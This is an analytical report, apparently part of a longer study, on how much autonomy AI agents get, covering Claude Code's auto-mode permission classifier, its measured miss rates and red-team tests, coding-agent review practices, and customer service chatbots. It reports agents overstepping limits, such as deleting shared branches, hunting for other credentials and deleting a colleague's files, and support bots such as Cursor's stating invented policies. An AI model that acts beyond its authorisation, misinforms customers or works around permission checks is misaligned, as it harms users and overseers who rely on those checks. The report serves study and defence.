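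The data date from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for all agents. Newer surveys have mixed results. In a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 managers at large companies, more than half said their teams' AI can act without routine review or complete whole processes without approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). But that survey also covered predictive analytics and older process automation, and it recorded what managers believed about their teams. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. In software releases, the share of firms that let automated checks alone approve some changes, or plan to, fell from 75% to 56% between July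 and August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

### Habit, defaults and competition

The stated factors seem to matter most when a team designs an agent or considers an unfamiliar request. Habit matters more once people use the agent every day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access, 69% were less willing to allow deletion, and 56% would never grant full control of the system. But a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some code planned to test whether it worked without reading any of it.

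People may also overestimate their own vigilance. About 70% of the respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, yet the professional testers in the Claude Code experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the user wants.

Asking people to write their own rules may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Writing rules in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automatic reviewer. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was already at work.

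Product defaults also affect autonomy. During Anthropic's February study, Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed the setting, which Anthropic says may explain part of the difference between new and experienced users. The company has since made its automatic classifier the default. The agent now has more autonomy when users keep the default, even though their work and tolerance for error haven't changed.

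The evidence on competition is weaker. The Vanson Bourne survey shows that managers feel pressure to move quickly, but not that this pressure decides which checks they drop. In the survey, 87% of managers said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective controls. But 45% named governance and responsible use among their highest priorities, while only 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Among companies that had deployed AI at speed, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems. Pogorelec gives no figure for slower companies, so it is unclear how much speed contributed.

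### Could agents handle more autonomy?

Anthropic argues there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests better models weren't the only cause. Anthropic thinks users' growing trust may also have contributed, in which case existing models could have worked alone for longer before people let them. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

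The smooth increase shows that users gave the agent longer jobs, not that their trust was justified, and the evidence on habit is a reason to doubt that it always is. The staff figures are stronger evidence of justified trust because results improved as interventions fell. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the models improved over the same months, so people may have intervened less because newer models needed less help. That wouldn't mean people had been giving the agent less autonomy than it could handle.

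Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, whereas a typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures how difficult the task is and Anthropic's measures how long the model runs. METR's estimate is also based on a 50% success rate. If an agent in the refund shop wrongly paid half of 1,000 requests, the shop would lose $15,000 a week to save $3,000.

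How much autonomy a model seems able to handle depends heavily on the success rate required. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex task an agent can complete above a chosen success rate. By that definition, a model may be ready for long tasks at a 50% success rate but only for much shorter ones at 99%. Neither rate measures how many of the failures anyone would notice.

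Many people who deploy agents limit them because they lack evidence of how often the agents would cause harm if they worked alone. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) found through interviews that health care AI systems advertised as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning work as tightly constrained assistants. A hospital can't infer from a high score on a diagnostic benchmark how often a system would harm patients without supervision, so these constraints don't necessarily waste capability.

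More autonomy may also weaken the supervision meant to make it safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced programmers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. A firm that relies on its staff to step in at the right moment may find that they have stopped watching for problems.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found every type of failure in its taxonomy at both lower and higher levels of autonomy, so supporters of more autonomy can argue that restricting agents has its own failures. For example, the one operation that matters may have no approval step, or people may approve everything. But the paper also notes that a more autonomous agent's mistake can affect the outside world before the user reviews it, so the same type of failure may be harder to undo.

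Some unused autonomy probably exists in work that is easy to test and reverse, such as programming in a sandbox. The case is weaker in other fields. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check, and that verifying work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. To show that agents could safely do more alone in those fields, someone would have to count the errors in unchecked work, which neither Anthropic's study nor the survey by Pan and colleagues did.

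## What are coding agents allowed to do without review?

Companies give agents more freedom in software than in most other work, because mistakes in code are often easy to find and undo. Suppose the online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug on its checkout page. The shop's programmers have written automatic tests that take little effort to run and reveal many mistakes within minutes. They keep the code under version control, a system that records every change, so anyone can restore an earlier version. The agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone has to merge into the main version of the code. The change doesn't affect customers until the shop deploys the merged code to its live website.

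In the break-even rule, tests reduce the work needed for a check, and version control reduces the loss from a missed error. The release step gives the shop time to find the error before it does harm.

Some errors escape these protections. Code with a security flaw can pass every test, because ordinary tests cover what customers do and not what a thief might try. The thief may also be the first to notice the flaw, and restoring the old code won't bring back stolen customer records. A data migration, which changes how a live database stores its records, is hard to undo because version control covers the code but not the data. The shop would have to restore a backup and lose every order placed since. Work on live infrastructure, such as servers and cloud storage, often has no release step, so a command takes effect as soon as the agent runs it. PocketOS lost its database this way in nine seconds.

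A coding agent needs different rules for editing files and for running commands, even within the same job.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and by July all users could turn it on.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the code, go ahead, as do actions the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the programmer can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to a classifier, a separate language model.

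The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning. If it blocks an action, the model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step, and that second decision is final. Most actions pass the filter, so only a few need the slower, more expensive reasoning.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision for the worse. It leaves out the material because a web page or file may contain an attacker's hidden instructions, which a separate program looks for before the agent reads them. Leaving both out makes the classifier a more independent check, since the same misleading text can't fool both models, but it also removes useful facts.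 For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up.

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to stop agents that try to help but do more than the user wanted. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent that couldn't log in to a service started searching for other credentials. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

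### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and it missed about nine of them (17%).

The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, adding the slower stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through about one more overreaching action. A needless block usually requires only a single retry, so a company whose agents can reach live systems might prefer the fast filter alone. But the approval prompts return after twenty blocks. With the fast filter alone, an agent would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000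 with both stages, which block 0.4% of harmless actions.

Frequent prompts are also risky, because users find ways to avoid them. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, so for users with such rules it is a stricter check than they had before.

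The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, and a larger sample collected the same way would too. Such overreaching may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

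In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Few people may be that careful, since the paid testers in its later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

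### When the request is ambiguous

The outside stress test mentioned earlier, from April 2026, found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine operations work, such as restarting services and clearing out old files. Each request had a clear goal but unclear limits. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and they compared each with an answer key that defined what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded those limits.

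Part of the difference from 17% is because more than a third of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. But even on the 160 actions it did evaluate, the classifier missed 70% of those it should have stopped. It blocked 32% of permitted actions and 30% of forbidden ones, so on these requests a block gave almost no indication of whether the user had authorised the action.

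Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests covered very different work. A later experiment shows how much the wording of the requests matters. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, and on OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 80% and Codex's 93%.

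Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the deletion. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

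When the rules were stated for all the tasks, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the forbidden actions instead of 67%, and blocked 2% of the permitted ones instead of 42%. The 67% comes from repeating the original test. Three runs on the same 24 actions gave 13, 10 and 16 misses, so none of these percentages is precise. Stating the rules had an even larger effect on the agents. When they redid the tasks, none of them attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

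This suggests that telling an agent its limits may prevent more harm than improving the checker. But Yang and colleagues took their rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete. A real user may not realise that a rule is missing until the agent does something it would have forbidden. A company could write down standing rules, such as never deleting another employee's files, but it would have to keep them up to date.

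Using a stronger model as the checker was not a reliable fix. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, it cut misses from ten to one, but only because the model refused every request that reached the slower stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134, which the miss rate doesn't measure.

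In the same test on several models, stating the rules cut the checker's miss rate from 58% to 9%. Also showing the checker what the agent's tools had returned cut it to 2%, but without the rules, this information made no overall difference. Anthropic withholds most of it to protect its classifier from instructions hidden by attackers, and accepts more mistakes about which job or file an action affects as a result.

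It isn't always clear what should count as a checker's mistake. Even with the rules stated, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors. Under the break-even rule, some of them might be acceptable, because blocking an action has downsides too. But if the agent deletes a coworker's files, the coworker loses them without having agreed to the risk.

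### Later changes

Anthropic strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The main change was to give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, but the classifier also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen.

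Anthropic also commissioned a test of hidden instructions, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. This result provides little evidence of how well the classifier works, because fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against the latest models even with the permission checks off. The low success rate seems to be due mostly to the models themselves.

The published miss rates for auto mode now range from 6% to 70% of the actions that reached the classifier:

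| Actions the classifier should have stopped | Published | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside the company | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Real overreaching actions by agents | March 2026 | 17% |
| Forbidden actions after ambiguous requests | April 2026 | 70% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | August 2026 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks, after the changes | August 2026 | 7% |
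| Forbidden actions after ambiguous requests, newer version | November 2026 | 54% |
| The same forbidden actions, with the rules stated | November 2026 | 8% |

The classifier did best on actions that looked dangerous by themselves, such as sending company data to a stranger, and worst on ordinary actions that were wrong only because of a rule nobody had mentioned. The fall from 70% to 54% may reflect a better product, but the later test had only 24 actions, so it could also be chance. A company choosing a rate for its own calculation needs the one from the row that most resembles its work. Work in which programmers give short instructions about shared systems probably resembles the ambiguous tests.

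### The current defaults

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for recent versions used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

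Manual mode is still the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and for automated runs with no user present. Those runs block any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole company.

By default, the classifier blocks deployments to live systems, data migrations, changes to shared infrastructure and mass deletion of cloud storage. These are largely the cases where tests and version control give the least protection. It also blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request or disabling the automatic tests.

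Auto mode now lets an agent push changes straight to a project's main branch, the version from which teams usually release. In March, Anthropic had listed this among the actions that auto mode blocks. A team that relies on pull requests for review therefore can't count on auto mode to enforce them. It needs either branch protection, which blocks direct changes on the server, or a rule that makes the agent ask before it pushes.

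Other changes deal with how users give consent, the weakness behind most of the misses in March. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. The classifier also enforces limits that a user states in conversation, such as "don't push". However, Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so a rule in the settings is safer.

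Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That makes sense for long jobs, but Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits of a request are unclear. Their results suggest that a short question could prevent many of the errors the classifier misses.

### From running commands to releasing code

Checking each command reveals little about the quality of the finished code. An agent could stay within its permissions and still write a checkout page that charges the wrong tax. A company has to decide separately whether to release the code without anyone reading it.

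Plumb reports that in an August 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, 32% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents already let some low-risk agents or changes go live on automatic tests alone, and another 24% were building towards it within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in VentureBeat's July survey, while the share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

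A fall this large in a month is surprising, and part of it may be due to differences in who answered. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its readers and panel members, who chose to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations that use autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. August's respondents also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%.

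The July figure may have been unusually high. An earlier survey in the series, republished by Machine Learning Times, put the share at about two-thirds, and the decline from that level is only about ten points. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many firms are still undecided about unreviewed releases, but weak evidence that businesses in general have turned against them.

Firms have good reason to hesitate. Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers in the previous 12 months. The figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, because a firm with one failure in 1,000 releases counts the same as a firm with fifty. Plumb also doesn't report how many of the failed releases a person had reviewed, so the figure can't show how many failures a reviewer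 would have prevented.

VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, a summary of the July survey, reports that the firms most likely to remove people from the process were those that had already suffered such a failure. These firms may have learned little from it, or both answers may reflect heavier use of agents, since firms that release more agent-written changes also have more chances to fail.

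### What companies do with agent-written code

In 2025, fully autonomous coding agents produced very little of companies' code. According to a talk at that year's AI Engineer Code conference, 44% of companies had used one in the previous three months, mostly to try it out, but these agents accounted for less than 0.2% of detected pull requests.

AI now writes much more code than it did then, but large companies may still review it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code at Google was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Google says human developers review the AI-generated code.

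Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development while people remain involved. However, a person can be involved by steering an agent's work without reading all the code it writes.

Companies that use auto mode often let an agent work alone and have people review the result. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. The agent had spent the night running experiments to improve a measurable score. According to Anthropic, Adobe uses agents to build and test pages for its website, and its engineers review the finished pull requests. Reviewing pull requests, as both companies do, takes much less attention than approving every command. However, the reviewer has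 to recognise a silent defect in finished code, which many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to do.

Some users keep stricter rules for particular actions. The Nuro engineer turns off auto mode when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, so he can read each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Both rules concern communication more than code quality. A colleague may read a message within seconds, so there is almost no time to undo it.

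An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks each of the agent's actions by hand when he works on live infrastructure. He told Vorwerck that he weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and "how catastrophic that would be". This is close to the break-even rule, but he uses judgement instead of an estimated error rate.

Anthropic published these customer stories to promote auto mode, so they probably leave out companies that had bad experiences. Even so, Vorwerck doesn't describe any company merging agent-written code that nobody has read. The VentureBeat survey suggests that some companies do, but its respondents are anonymous and allow it only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

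Companies can also respond to a serious failure without adding a reviewer, as Replit and Railway did when they made their customers' databases harder to destroy. These safeguards don't catch code that runs normally but gives the wrong answer. Companies still depend on tests and whoever reads the pull request to find those errors.

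## What are customer service agents allowed to settle on their own?

A customer service agent's work is harder to check than a coding agent's. The agent may handle thousands of short conversations a day, each worth a few dollars to the company, and there is no ready-made test for whether it gave a customer the right answer. Often only the customer reads the answer, and many customers can't spot a mistake because they don't know the company's policy. The main safeguard is a human colleague who can take over, so the company has to decide what the agent may settle alone and when it must hand a conversation to that colleague.

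### Answers, account changes and payments

The refund shop's agent could do three kinds of work, and each needs a different limit:

| Task | Example | Possible limit | Who would notice a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | How long a customer has to return a kettle | The agent answers only from the written policy | The customer, perhaps weeks later |
| Changing an account | A new email address | The customer proves who they are, and the shop notifies the old address | The account's owner, if they read the notice |
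| Paying money | A refund for a broken kettle | The payment system refuses anything above $50 without a clerk | The customer if the refund is too small, probably nobody if it is too large |

Payments are the easiest actions to limit, even though they look the most dangerous, because a payment system can refuse any refund above a set amount, such as $50. False statements are harder to limit because no system can reliably block them. Account changes can be riskier than they look. A thief who persuades the agent to change an email address could reset the password and order goods, even though the shop can reverse the change in seconds. Holding new orders for a day after such a change would give the real owner time to object.

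An agent can cause failures just by answering questions, which seems the safest task because the agent only writes text. The failures at Air Canada and Cursor, described below, were both wrong answers from systems that didn't need to access an account or pay anyone.

### Refund caps and escalation rules

Few companies seem to publish their refund caps. Salesforce, which sells customer service agents, quotes Louise Barrere of the consultancy Accenture as saying that systems that process claims may let an agent settle small reimbursements but require a person to approve larger ones. She gives no figure for the threshold. Companies have a good reason to keep the cap secret, because a fraudster who knew it was $50 would claim $49 to avoid human review.

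The same fraudster could claim $49 five times, so the shop needs a limit per customer as well as a daily cap. It can use the break-even rule to estimate the cap for a single refund. Caps limit overpayment but don't prevent the agent from wrongly refusing a refund, so the shop should also let customers take any refusal to a clerk.

Salesforce recommends "hybrid reasoning", which combines fixed rules with the model's judgement. Jayesh Govindarajan, who leads its AI engineering, describes an online retailer whose agent can be creative when it recommends products but must follow strict rules when it answers questions about an order. In the refund shop, the model could work out what the customer wants from their message. An ordinary program would then look up the purchase date, apply the deadline and calculate the refund. The model could no longer miscount the days, but it could still mistake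 a complaint about a broken kettle for a change of mind.

Salesforce sets some limits that the companies buying its agents can't remove, such as blocking offensive language. The buyers decide which jobs the agent does, how much it may improvise and when it must hand over to a person. Kathy Baxter, who works on responsible AI at Salesforce, advises a staged rollout, in which buyers widen an agent's permissions step by step as its measured record justifies. Barrere has seen some clients do the opposite, giving an agent broad freedom in trials with their own staff and adding restrictions before customers use it. This also makes sense, because employees know the policies and can report mistakes. Salesforce gives no error rates to support its advice, so the design is plausible but unproven.

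Escalation rules usually depend on what the customer wants. CX Today, a trade publication, suggests letting AI handle routine policy and order-status questions, along with clear payment queries if it has verified account data. It would send disputes, exceptions, complaints, and customers who seem distressed or confused to a person. CX Today based these rules on its own analysis of public statements by Klarna, a payments company, and Klarna did not release them itself.

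The scheme would have missed both wrong answers below, because each began as an ordinary policy question and the customer had no reason to complain yet. The shop could add triggers that depend on the answer, such as a program that sends the conversation to a clerk whenever the agent states a rule that isn't in the written policy.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, three days after Moffatt sent a screenshot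 of the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay the difference.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

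Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A company that relies on customers to catch its chatbot's mistakes may therefore still have to pay for those mistakes.

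Rivers left open whether contract terms could protect a company in this situation. Air Canada said that its terms did, but it never produced the relevant ones, so the defence failed for lack of evidence. Another company might do better with a clearly worded term, and a small claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often language models get policies wrong. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and it would apply at least as well to a modern agent.

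### Cursor's invented login rule

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, the coding tool later involved in the PocketOS incident, found that switching between devices logged them out, and they asked customer support why. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a reply signed "Sam" called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription". Sam was an AI system, and no such policy existed.

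A user posted about the reply on Hacker News and Reddit, and the news spread quickly among programmers, some of whom said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised and said that customers were free to use several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that a software bug that appeared on slow connections apparently caused the logouts. The company fixed the bug, refunded the user who raised the issue, and began labelling support emails written by AI.

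The false answer could also have kept engineers from hearing about the bug sooner, because customers who believe that logouts are company policy stop reporting them as a fault. A human support worker might have guessed wrong too, but after several customers reported the same new problem, someone would probably have asked an engineer.

Labelling the emails makes customers more careful, which is fairer to them, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. It also moves some of the checking to the customer, and under Rivers's reasoning that might not protect the company.

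### Why "resolved" does not mean "right"

Companies often judge a customer service agent by its resolution rate, the share of conversations it closes without a human. The rate is easy to track because software can count handovers. But Moffatt's conversation would have counted as a success, since the chatbot answered the question without an employee's help and Moffatt went on to buy two flights.

Suppose the refund shop's agent closes 700 of 1,000 conversations by itself. In 560 the customer gets the right answer, in 80 the customer accepts a wrong one, and in 60 the customer gives up. The resolution rate is 70%, but only 56% of customers get a correct answer from the agent. Suppose the shop then makes the "speak to a person" button harder to find, and another 50 customers give up. The resolution rate rises to 75%, although the agent hasn't improved and 50 people who would have received help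 don't get it.

The rate also penalises an agent for following policy. If the policy requires a clerk to handle a disputed charge, the agent should hand it over, but each handover lowers its score.

Satisfaction surveys have a related weakness, because customers rate an answer before they know whether it is true. They may also like mistakes in their favour. The agent in Todd's account won good reviews by approving refunds outside company policy, so it would have scored well on resolution and satisfaction while losing the company money.

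Counting customers who come back with the same problem is better because it reveals some failed answers, but it misses people who gave up or never discovered the mistake. It can also miss people who return by another route, as Moffatt did by submitting a refund form and writing emails.

### Klarna's assistant, 2024 to 2026

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, introduced an AI customer service assistant in 2024. The reported results are unusually detailed, though nearly all of the figures come from Klarna itself. In a 2025 interview with Big Technology, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled about 1.3 million requests a month, work previously done by about 800 people. Klarna also said the assistant covered two-thirds of customer service chats, matched human agents on average customer satisfaction and received 25% fewer repeat inquiries.

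By those numbers, each person had handled about 1,600 requests a month, or nearly 80 per working day, so most requests must have been short. Siemiatkowski later gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as a typical question, according to the trade publication CX Dive. An AI agent that can look up the account should rarely get that wrong.

Klarna's customer service costs per transaction fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to CX Dive's report on the company's results. The comparison starts before Klarna introduced the assistant, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The cost would also fall if fewer customers asked for help, either because they had no problems or because they had given up on getting an answer.

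In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality", as Fortune (2025) recounts. Klarna started hiring human agents again and said that customers should always be able to reach one. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted". The assistant's workload kept growing, though many people took the hiring as a retreat from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to Siemiatkowski.

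Klarna reported steady customer satisfaction while, by its chief executive's account, quality suffered. The decline may have affected only a few difficult conversations, which would hardly change an average, or satisfaction scores may be bad at detecting lower quality. Either way, a company that watched only the average would have missed the problem. Comparing the AI's satisfaction scores with those of human agents isn't quite fair either, because people now take more of the hard cases, where customers are probably less happy whoever helps them.

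These figures don't show how many of the assistant's answers were correct. Even if 99.9% were correct, it would give about 1,300 wrong answers a month.

Klarna has since begun to extend the actions its AI can take. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that can handle returns, buy products and book restaurants, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). Customers don't pay for a purchase until it arrives, so they should have a chance to notice a wrong purchase before paying. Restaurant bookings don't have this delay, but mistakes in them usually matter less.

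### Commonwealth Bank's reversed job cuts

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on a different measure, the number of calls its voice bot kept away from staff. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

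In August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs weren't redundant. The 45 workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with their redundancy pay.

The bank didn't say in its statement that the bot gave wrong answers. Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls grows by more than that. Some of the extra calls may have come from people the bot had failed to help, but neither side published data that would show whether they did.

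Even the bank's own figure seems too small to justify the cuts. If each call takes 15 minutes, 2,000 calls are 500 hours a week, the work of about 13 full-time staff rather than 45. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later. But an agent's wrong answers do less harm when someone is available to correct them, so a company that cuts staff based on an untested forecast weakens its main safeguard.

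The bank continued to use AI and cut jobs after the reversal. It had an AI agent that connects customers with support, and in 2026 it planned to extend the agent beyond its retail business, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank would probably have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year, and that a parliamentary committee had called in the heads of Australia's four largest banks. Some of those jobs went overseas and many weren't in call centres, so the total is weak evidence of how well the bank's AI agents work.

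### One wrong answer, thousands of times

An AI agent that gets a policy wrong is more likely than a human employee to give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and to keep giving it until someone corrects the source. When one employee misremembers a policy, a colleague may still get it right.

Suppose an airline's agent has 10,000 conversations a day, and one in 1,000 is about bereavement fares. If it makes the same mistake as Air Canada's chatbot, it misinforms ten people a day. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's mistake 89 days after Moffatt's conversation, and in that time the agent would misinform 890 people. If a fifth of them buy tickets because of the answer and lose $650 each, they lose about $116,000 in total.

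Most of these customers may never get that money back. If only one in ten persists as far as Moffatt did, the airline pays out about $12,000 and its customers lose the other $104,000. An airline that counts only its own payouts will spend too little on checking. It might also assume that one complaint means only one error occurred.

Correcting the agent protects future customers but not those who have already booked. The agent has an advantage over a telephone clerk here, because the company can keep a written record of every conversation. When the company discovers a wrong answer, it can search those records for everyone who received that answer and offer them a refund.

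### Auditing closed conversations

To find a wrong answer, someone has to read conversations that seemed to go well, much as Dayos audits its IT agent's decisions. In customer service, the sample should come from conversations the agent closed by itself, since an employee has already seen the ones it handed over. The reviewer needs the customer's records and the policy that applied that day. Hiding the customer's rating until the reviewer has judged the answer would also help, because a high rating could make a wrong answer look better.

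Reading conversations at random usually catches common mistakes but often misses an answer that is always wrong on an unusual topic. If 1% of the agent's answers are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. In the airline example, 300 random conversations would have only a 26% chance of including one about bereavement fares. If the airline instead sorted its conversations by topic and read five from each of 60 topics, it would still read 300 but would be sure to cover bereavement fares.

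A transcript won't always show whether a customer gave up or left satisfied. The company can ask a few customers who left without replying whether they still have the problem. It can also look for customers who later phoned, wrote or filled in a form about the same order.

Audits are slow, so a company with thousands of conversations a day also needs automatic alarms. A sudden rise in questions about one subject, such as unexpected logouts, should alert an employee even if the agent closes every conversation. The company can send the agent a fixed list of policy questions every day and compare the replies with approved answers. It should ask each question several times, because an agent that answers correctly once may get the same question wrong the next time.

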